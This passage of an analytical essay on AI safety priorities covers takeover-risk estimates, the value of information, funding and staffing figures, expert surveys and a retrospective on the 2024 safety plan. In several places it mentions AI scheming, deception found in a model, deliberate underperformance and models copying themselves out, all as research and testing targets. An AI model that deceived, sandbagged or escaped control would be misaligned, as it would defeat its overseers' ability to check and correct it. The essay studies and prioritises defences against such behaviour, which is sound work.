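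These odds matter because Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would therefore cut the overall risk by nearly seven points. Few technical projects could be expected to reduce it as much, but nobody knows how much effort such a shift would take.

### What is it worth to find out?

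Reducing uncertainty takes time and money, and it helps only if the answer could change what somebody does. Economists call the expected benefit the value of information. Suppose, with invented figures, that a funder can make one large grant, to either alignment or security. The funder thinks there is a 60% chance that alignment is the bottleneck and a 40% chance that security is. The grant adds 20 percentage points to the chance of safe deployment if it goes to the bottleneck, and nothing otherwise.

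Funding alignment now yields an average of 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. If the funder could learn the answer first, the grant would always go to the right place and yield 20 points, so knowing it is worth 8 points.

Real studies are less reliable. One that identifies the bottleneck correctly 80% of the time would raise the expected benefit from 12 points to 16. One that is right 60% of the time would add nothing, since the funder would do just as well by backing alignment without it. Waiting for a study also reduces the benefit of the grant. If the delay cut the benefit of the right grant from 20 points to 12, even perfect knowledge would add nothing.

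More information is also less valuable when the decision is already clear. If the funder were 95% sure that alignment was the bottleneck, finding out would add only 1 point. For this reason, the arrival date may be less worth investigating than its uncertainty suggests. A secure data centre that takes three years will be late whether automated research arrives in February 2027 or mid-2028, so in both cases the company should start now or find a substitute. Better forecasts would help more with choices between quick and slow measures, such as Anthropic's decision in May to put ordinary security improvements ahead of research on isolated networks.

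### Observations that would change priorities

Evidence about scheming would probably change priorities most. If researchers caught a leading model scheming after ordinary training, developers would have strong reason to stop using it for safety research, and governments might find a halt easier to justify. A reliable way to detect scheming would instead make it safer to hand safety research to AI, and security could then become the bottleneck.

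The next few models will help explain the acceleration. If OpenAI's loss goes back to falling as slowly as it did before, gw's backlog was probably the cause, and projects that take two or three years become somewhat more attractive again. If the pace doubles again while computing power grows as before, AI is probably speeding up its own development. Stopgaps and an early pause would then deserve most of the effort.

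Some of this information already exists. Members of Congress could ask to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal to subpoena it. Getting it would cost far less than a new study, and lawmakers could use it when they set the starting dates of their bills.

METR's request that models design new evaluations is also worth repeating with each generation. So far, its researchers have found no AI-designed evaluation useful. If that changes, AI could begin to speed up safety work that has no clear score, where it now helps least. It would be a bad sign if researchers found such evaluations convincing and later discovered they were flawed, because that would mean people cannot reliably check this kind of work.

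For security, the most useful figure would be how much an isolated network slows research. Anthropic has measured the loss of productivity in its prototypes. A 5% loss would remove much of the case against building such networks, while a 40% loss would push developers towards protections that slow research less and shared rules that slow every company equally.

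## Do funding and attention go to the bottlenecks?

Funders and researchers have to choose what to work on before anyone has answered these questions. They have several times as much money as they had two years ago, so a poor choice wastes more.

The value of another dollar or researcher depends on how much sooner, or how much more probably, a prerequisite will be ready as a result, so a small budget does not prove that an area is neglected. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety tests receive $200 million a year and tools for verifying international agreements receive $10 million. If another $10 million would bring the tests forward by two weeks and the verification tools by four months, the tools look like the better use of the money. But if the tools' developers are waiting for a government to let them into a data centre, the extra money may not help, and the small budget is reasonable.

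The gain also depends on how likely each measure is to be the bottleneck. If there is a 50% chance that tests are the bottleneck, cutting two weeks from them saves one week on average. If the chance for verification is only 20%, cutting four months from it still saves about three and a half weeks on average, so a funder can be right to back verification even though it is less likely to be the bottleneck.

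Most published figures are totals. They show where money and staff have gone, and only hint at what more of them would achieve.

### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the field's largest private funder. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These totals cover technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations).

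The funder does not say how much of this went to security, but it names some of its largest grants:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI
- an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety

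All four grants pay mainly for research and forecasting rather than for securing data centres or verifying agreements, though the four are only the examples the funder chose to mention. A commitment can also cover more than one year's spending, and Redwood's grant comes to about $35 million a year.

Other private funders are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, allocated about $34 million in 2025, including roughly $29 million to organisations working on AI. That estimate covers whole organisations and does not separate research from policy. The AI Safety Fund, which large AI companies and several philanthropists set up in late 2023, has just over $10 million in total. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round in which 11 projects shared more than $5 million. More than 100 projects had applied.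 Some of the rejected proposals were presumably weak, but good small projects may still lack money while large organisations receive more than ever.

Government money is harder to add up. Britain launched the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, but public budgets often cover several years and pay for advice to ministers as well as research. AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders mostly estimate it from the size of their safety teams.

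### Who does the work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field at about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 others in areas such as policy and advocacy. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. Technical staff have grown by about 21% a year, which doubles their number roughly every three and a half years.

These figures are rough guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One reader noticed that the new edition had raised the figures for earlier years, and calculated that the 2025 count might be 50% to 100% too low. That would put the technical staff at 900 to 1,200.

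The analysis gives each organisation one speciality. Its entries add up to about 100 people at organisations that specialise in evaluations, half of them at the UK AI Security Institute. Organisations that specialise in interpretability have about 120, a third of them at Anthropic, whose safety staff also do many other things. Five small groups labelled "AI security" have 21 people in total, and several of these groups mainly test how easily someone can manipulate a model. The analysis has no category for protecting model weights or for verifying agreements.

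Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) counts differently. It covers technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects. It leaves out misuse, policy, data centres at SL4 and most work on restraining AI capabilities. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so many of their staff estimates are wide, such as 5 to 50 people for methods of controlling untrusted models and 10 to 100 for monitoring what models write as they reason.

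Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on repeatedly adjusting a model's training until it behaves better. That is almost as many people as the growth analysis counts in the whole technical field. Arb Research includes the company teams that train models after pretraining, whereas the growth analysis tries to count only teams that work on safety full time. Much of this training also makes the product more useful, so the size of the field depends heavily on whether the training counts as safety work.

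Safety is a small part of what large AI developers do, even on a generous count. Arb Research estimates that, among five of them, safety teams make up under 5% of staff at the company with the highest share and under 1% at the company with the lowest. These low percentages would matter less if safety staff had enough computing power and the authority to delay a model, but headcounts don't measure either.

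### What experts rank highest

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the institute IAPS, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work. Of the 515 people invited between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 took part. Each rated only areas they knew, about five on average.

Respondents scored areas from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score measured how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. The tractability score measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to rank the areas. The table shows some of the highest-ranked areas alongside several kinds of security work.

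| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and related abilities | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.7 |
| Protecting weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 |
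| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.0 |

Respondents considered controlling access as important as testing for deception, but it ranks far lower because they doubted that $10 million could achieve much in two years. Measures with long lead times are bound to score badly when judged on two-year results, although they need to start earliest. O'Brien and colleagues recognised this and recommended larger security programmes lasting two to five years.

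The exact order of the areas means little because so few people rated some of them. The importance score for chemical, biological and nuclear tests comes from three people, and if one of them had rated it a point lower, the area would have dropped from second place to fifth. The top-ranked area, predicting which new abilities appear as models grow, also rests on three or four ratings. Sixteen people rated methods of detecting hidden abilities, including those hidden by deliberate underperformance, so the scores of 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability are better evidence.

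The respondents were mostly computer scientists, and the survey left out policy. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that tests for dangerous abilities were underfunded, but the survey closed before most of the recent growth in funding, so this may no longer be true.

A larger group, of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, drew up a more recent list without scores in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The writers combined proposals from existing reports, then revised their draft after comments from a steering committee and from participants at a meeting in Singapore in May. This process is good at finding what a varied group can accept, but it is less useful to a funder who can afford only half the list, because nobody had to rank one priority above another.

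Several of the Singapore priorities match the bottlenecks in safety plans. The contributors want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, ways to check the AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and measures of how far companies have automated AI research. They also want hardware that would let a company or country prove, without revealing secrets, that it is keeping a commitment, and they list this among the few directions that matter in every area.

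### Comparing money with bottlenecks

Neither the funding figures nor the surveys use the same categories as a critical path, so any comparison is approximate.

| Possible bottleneck | Signs of money and staff | Expert opinion | Is it short of resources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | About 100 people in specialist organisations, plus company teams | Near the top of the IAPS survey, prominent in the Singapore list | Probably not overall, though some kinds of test may be |
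| Security of weights | No separate total, and company security staff are missing from the counts | Very important, but hard to advance with $10 million | Probably, for the slow projects |
| Alignment for automated research | Large new grants and company teams | Checking AI supervisors is a Singapore priority | Unclear, because the money is so new |
| Verifying agreements | Hardly appears in the counts | In the Singapore list, but policy was outside the IAPS survey | Probably, on thin evidence |

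Testing is the area with the best data. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the website version of Arb Research's review, lists 34 papers that year on general tests of capabilities, 13 on tests of how well models act by themselves, 11 on whether models understand their own situation, and only 6 on weapons of mass destruction, one of the highest-ranked areas in the IAPS survey. Paper counts are a poor measure of effort here, since developers have good reason to keep detailed weapons tests private. But the review gives some support to the view that testing as a whole is well resourced while the hardest tests are not.

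The security figures leave out what AI companies spend. These companies employ security engineers whom neither headcount includes, and some of their work protects model weights. Most philanthropists also can't afford the big construction projects, since Nevo estimated the cost of full-scale secure data centres at tens of billions of dollars. Private funders could still pay for designs, small trials and standards, which cost far less and have to come before construction.

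An extra $10 million would probably achieve the most in verification. The field has had little money so far, and much of the work can be done before there is an agreement. The main doubt is whether anyone will use the tools. If there is only a 10% chance of an agreement that needs them, finishing them a year sooner saves about five weeks on average, or more if having the tools makes an agreement more likely.

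### How the plan of 2024 turned out

*Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026, looks back at a plan that many safety researchers followed in 2024. Its author had helped write the original proposal for companies' if-then commitments. One reader objected that the plan belonged to a particular group of researchers rather than the whole field.

The plan had three steps. The first was to gain time, mainly by getting companies to promise to stop if their models became dangerous. The second was to build AI that could do useful research, and to align or control it well enough to use it safely. The methods only had to work on models that could perhaps double or triple the pace of research, not on superintelligence. The third was to use this AI labour to find the technical and political solutions that superintelligence requires.

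The author thinks the last step received the least effort. Many people hoped to improvise it when the time came. The plan assumed that researchers could specify alignment problems clearly enough for AI systems to work on them, even if those systems were good only at tasks with checkable answers.

That assumption now looks less likely to hold. Anthropic's agents did very well on alignment problems where results could be scored, but agents did badly on the open questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave them. Somebody therefore has to turn vague problems into ones that agents can solve, and people could have begun that work in 2024 without waiting for better models. This work is the clearest case in the retrospective of a bottleneck that received too little attention.

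Voluntary promises by single companies received a great deal of attention, but *Have we already lost?* argues that they now seem unlikely to hold. Most developers' policies were weaker than Anthropic's from the start, and Anthropic later loosened its own. The US government became hostile to much of the safety agenda, which made national rules and international cooperation harder.

This also reduced the value of testing. The plan had directed many talented people into it, partly because companies would need tests to know when to stop. A better test does not delay a company that will carry on whatever the result. The work was still useful, since OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results. But it was less useful than its supporters had expected, because it depended on a promise that companies were free to rewrite.

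The more ambitious technical research had not produced major results either. The author lists ambitious interpretability work, several mathematical research programmes, and proposals for AI scientists that do not act as agents. The author also thought AI was progressing fast enough that coding could realistically be almost fully automated by 2028, which left these programmes less time.

Some things went better than expected. Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI in model quality, despite having less computing power. *Have we already lost?* adds that everyday alignment and control methods kept working on more capable models than some people had predicted. The models' written reasoning was still fairly honest, and researchers had seen no deliberate attempts to sabotage AI companies' work. Most government institutes and company safety teams had survived, and some had grown.

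The Hugging Face break-in and the deception that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra make the April assessment of everyday methods look somewhat too hopeful. Both weaken the case for improvising the last step, though neither shows that a model is scheming.

The author also worries that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. Readers disputed this, and the growth analysis lists only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic out of about 600. Even if the true figure is several times higher, the claim depends on a judgement of skill that nobody can check. The concern is still reasonable, because if most of the best people work for one company, they may share its mistakes and are less free to work on measures that would restrain it.

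### Easy problems and decisive ones

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, was harsher in *The Field of AI Alignment* in December 2024. He compared the field to the man in the old joke who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thinks most researchers work on problems where they can make progress and avoid the ones that plausibly decide whether humanity survives. Newcomers, he says, often start with a hard problem, get nowhere, and drift towards something that produces results.

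The surveys and reviews partly support him. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied importance by tractability, so an important problem that nobody knows how to approach ranks low. Arb Research tried to include early and unclear work, but admits that it mostly captured problems people can already write papers about. Anyone who uses such lists to choose a topic or a grant will tend to add to work that is already popular.

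One reply is that a researcher who tests a safeguard soon learns whether it works, while someone developing a theory of superintelligence may be wrong for years without noticing. The disappointing record of the ambitious programmes strengthens this reply. But quick feedback on the wrong question can mislead, since a method that improves every month on a sycophancy test may not help detect scheming at all.

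Skills matter too, because a good evaluation engineer may be a poor mathematician and would then achieve little by switching to a problem merely because it is decisive. Wentworth proposed recruiting different people, with the technical ability of trained physicists. Coefficient Giving is applying a similar idea with a new institute for mathematicians, and approved the first grant 12 days after first speaking to the founder, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman. It is not yet known whether top mathematicians will find alignment problems that suit them.

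The remaining reply is that nobody knows which problems are decisive. Suppose an easy problem has a 10% chance of being decisive and the field has a 60% chance of solving it, while a hard problem has a 50% chance of being decisive and the field has a 5% chance of solving it. Work on the easy problem then adds 6 percentage points to the chance of success, and work on the hard one adds 2.5. On these totals, researchers are right to prefer the easy problem.

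The answer changes for the next researcher. If one more person raises the chance of solving either problem by a percentage point, the gain is 0.1 points from working on the easy problem and 0.5 from working on the hard one. So Wentworth can be right about where new researchers should work even if most existing work is worth doing. This assumes a newcomer would help as much on the hard problem as on the easy one, which his critics would deny. Some hard problems also need one person to think for a long time, and adding people would not solve them sooner.

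### What money cannot buy quickly

Much of the money now available is unspent because there are too few people to allocate it or do the work. Coefficient Giving says that its main limit is its own staff's time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new safety organisations, describes top talent as the bottleneck and says that nobody is responsible for some basic problems. A funder has some interest in saying this because it attracts applicants, but the figures also suggest a shortage of people.

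If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing power (an invented figure), $1 billion would pay for 2,000 researchers for a year, more than three times the technical staff in the 2025 count. At its past growth rate, the field would have gained only about 130 people in the following year. Funders can spend the rest on higher salaries, more computing power and longer grants. All of these may help, but higher salaries sometimes only move researchers between safety organisations.

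Even a well-funded organisation takes time to grow. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a research group that secured these funding commitments in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year. Experienced staff have to hire and train the newcomers, which leaves less time for their own research. This delay adds to a project's lead time, but few schedules include it.

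Governments have an even harder time. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that government AI safety institutes had struggled to keep their staff. He thinks philanthropy can train experts whom regulators later hire. That helps only if regulators can pay them enough to stay.

Researchers outside the companies also lack access to the models they need. A reader of the retrospective pointed out that many of the most worrying behaviours do not appear in small models, and that companies publish some results late or not at all. An outsider may spend months on a finding that a company already has. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommended subsidised access to frontier models. Grants can pay for computing power, but developers would have to agree to open their unreleased models.

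In other areas, people already know what to do. Casper and Mindermann describe the science of preventing AI-generated images of child abuse as fairly mature, with standards and adoption as the main obstacles. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. More research would do little if companies choose not to use the results. In those cases, funding laws, audits or public campaigns might do more for safe deployment than another research grant.

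In a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 111 national security experts similarly named speed and legal frameworks as the biggest obstacles to dealing with AI-driven threats. The survey also found that the US government cannot verify what frontier developers claim about their models. Hiring more technical staff would help with verification, but Congress would still have to grant the legal powers.

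Much more money may be coming. Smith cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year and gave 3% of the spending to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, according to The Next Web (2026), but that covers all its causes, including disease.

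Coefficient Giving is expanding early, partly so that organisations will be able to use such money well. It argues that a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. The forecasts make this more urgent. If donors can sell their shares in early 2027 and a new organisation needs a year to hire staff, it will start serious work in 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to have taken over AI research before then.
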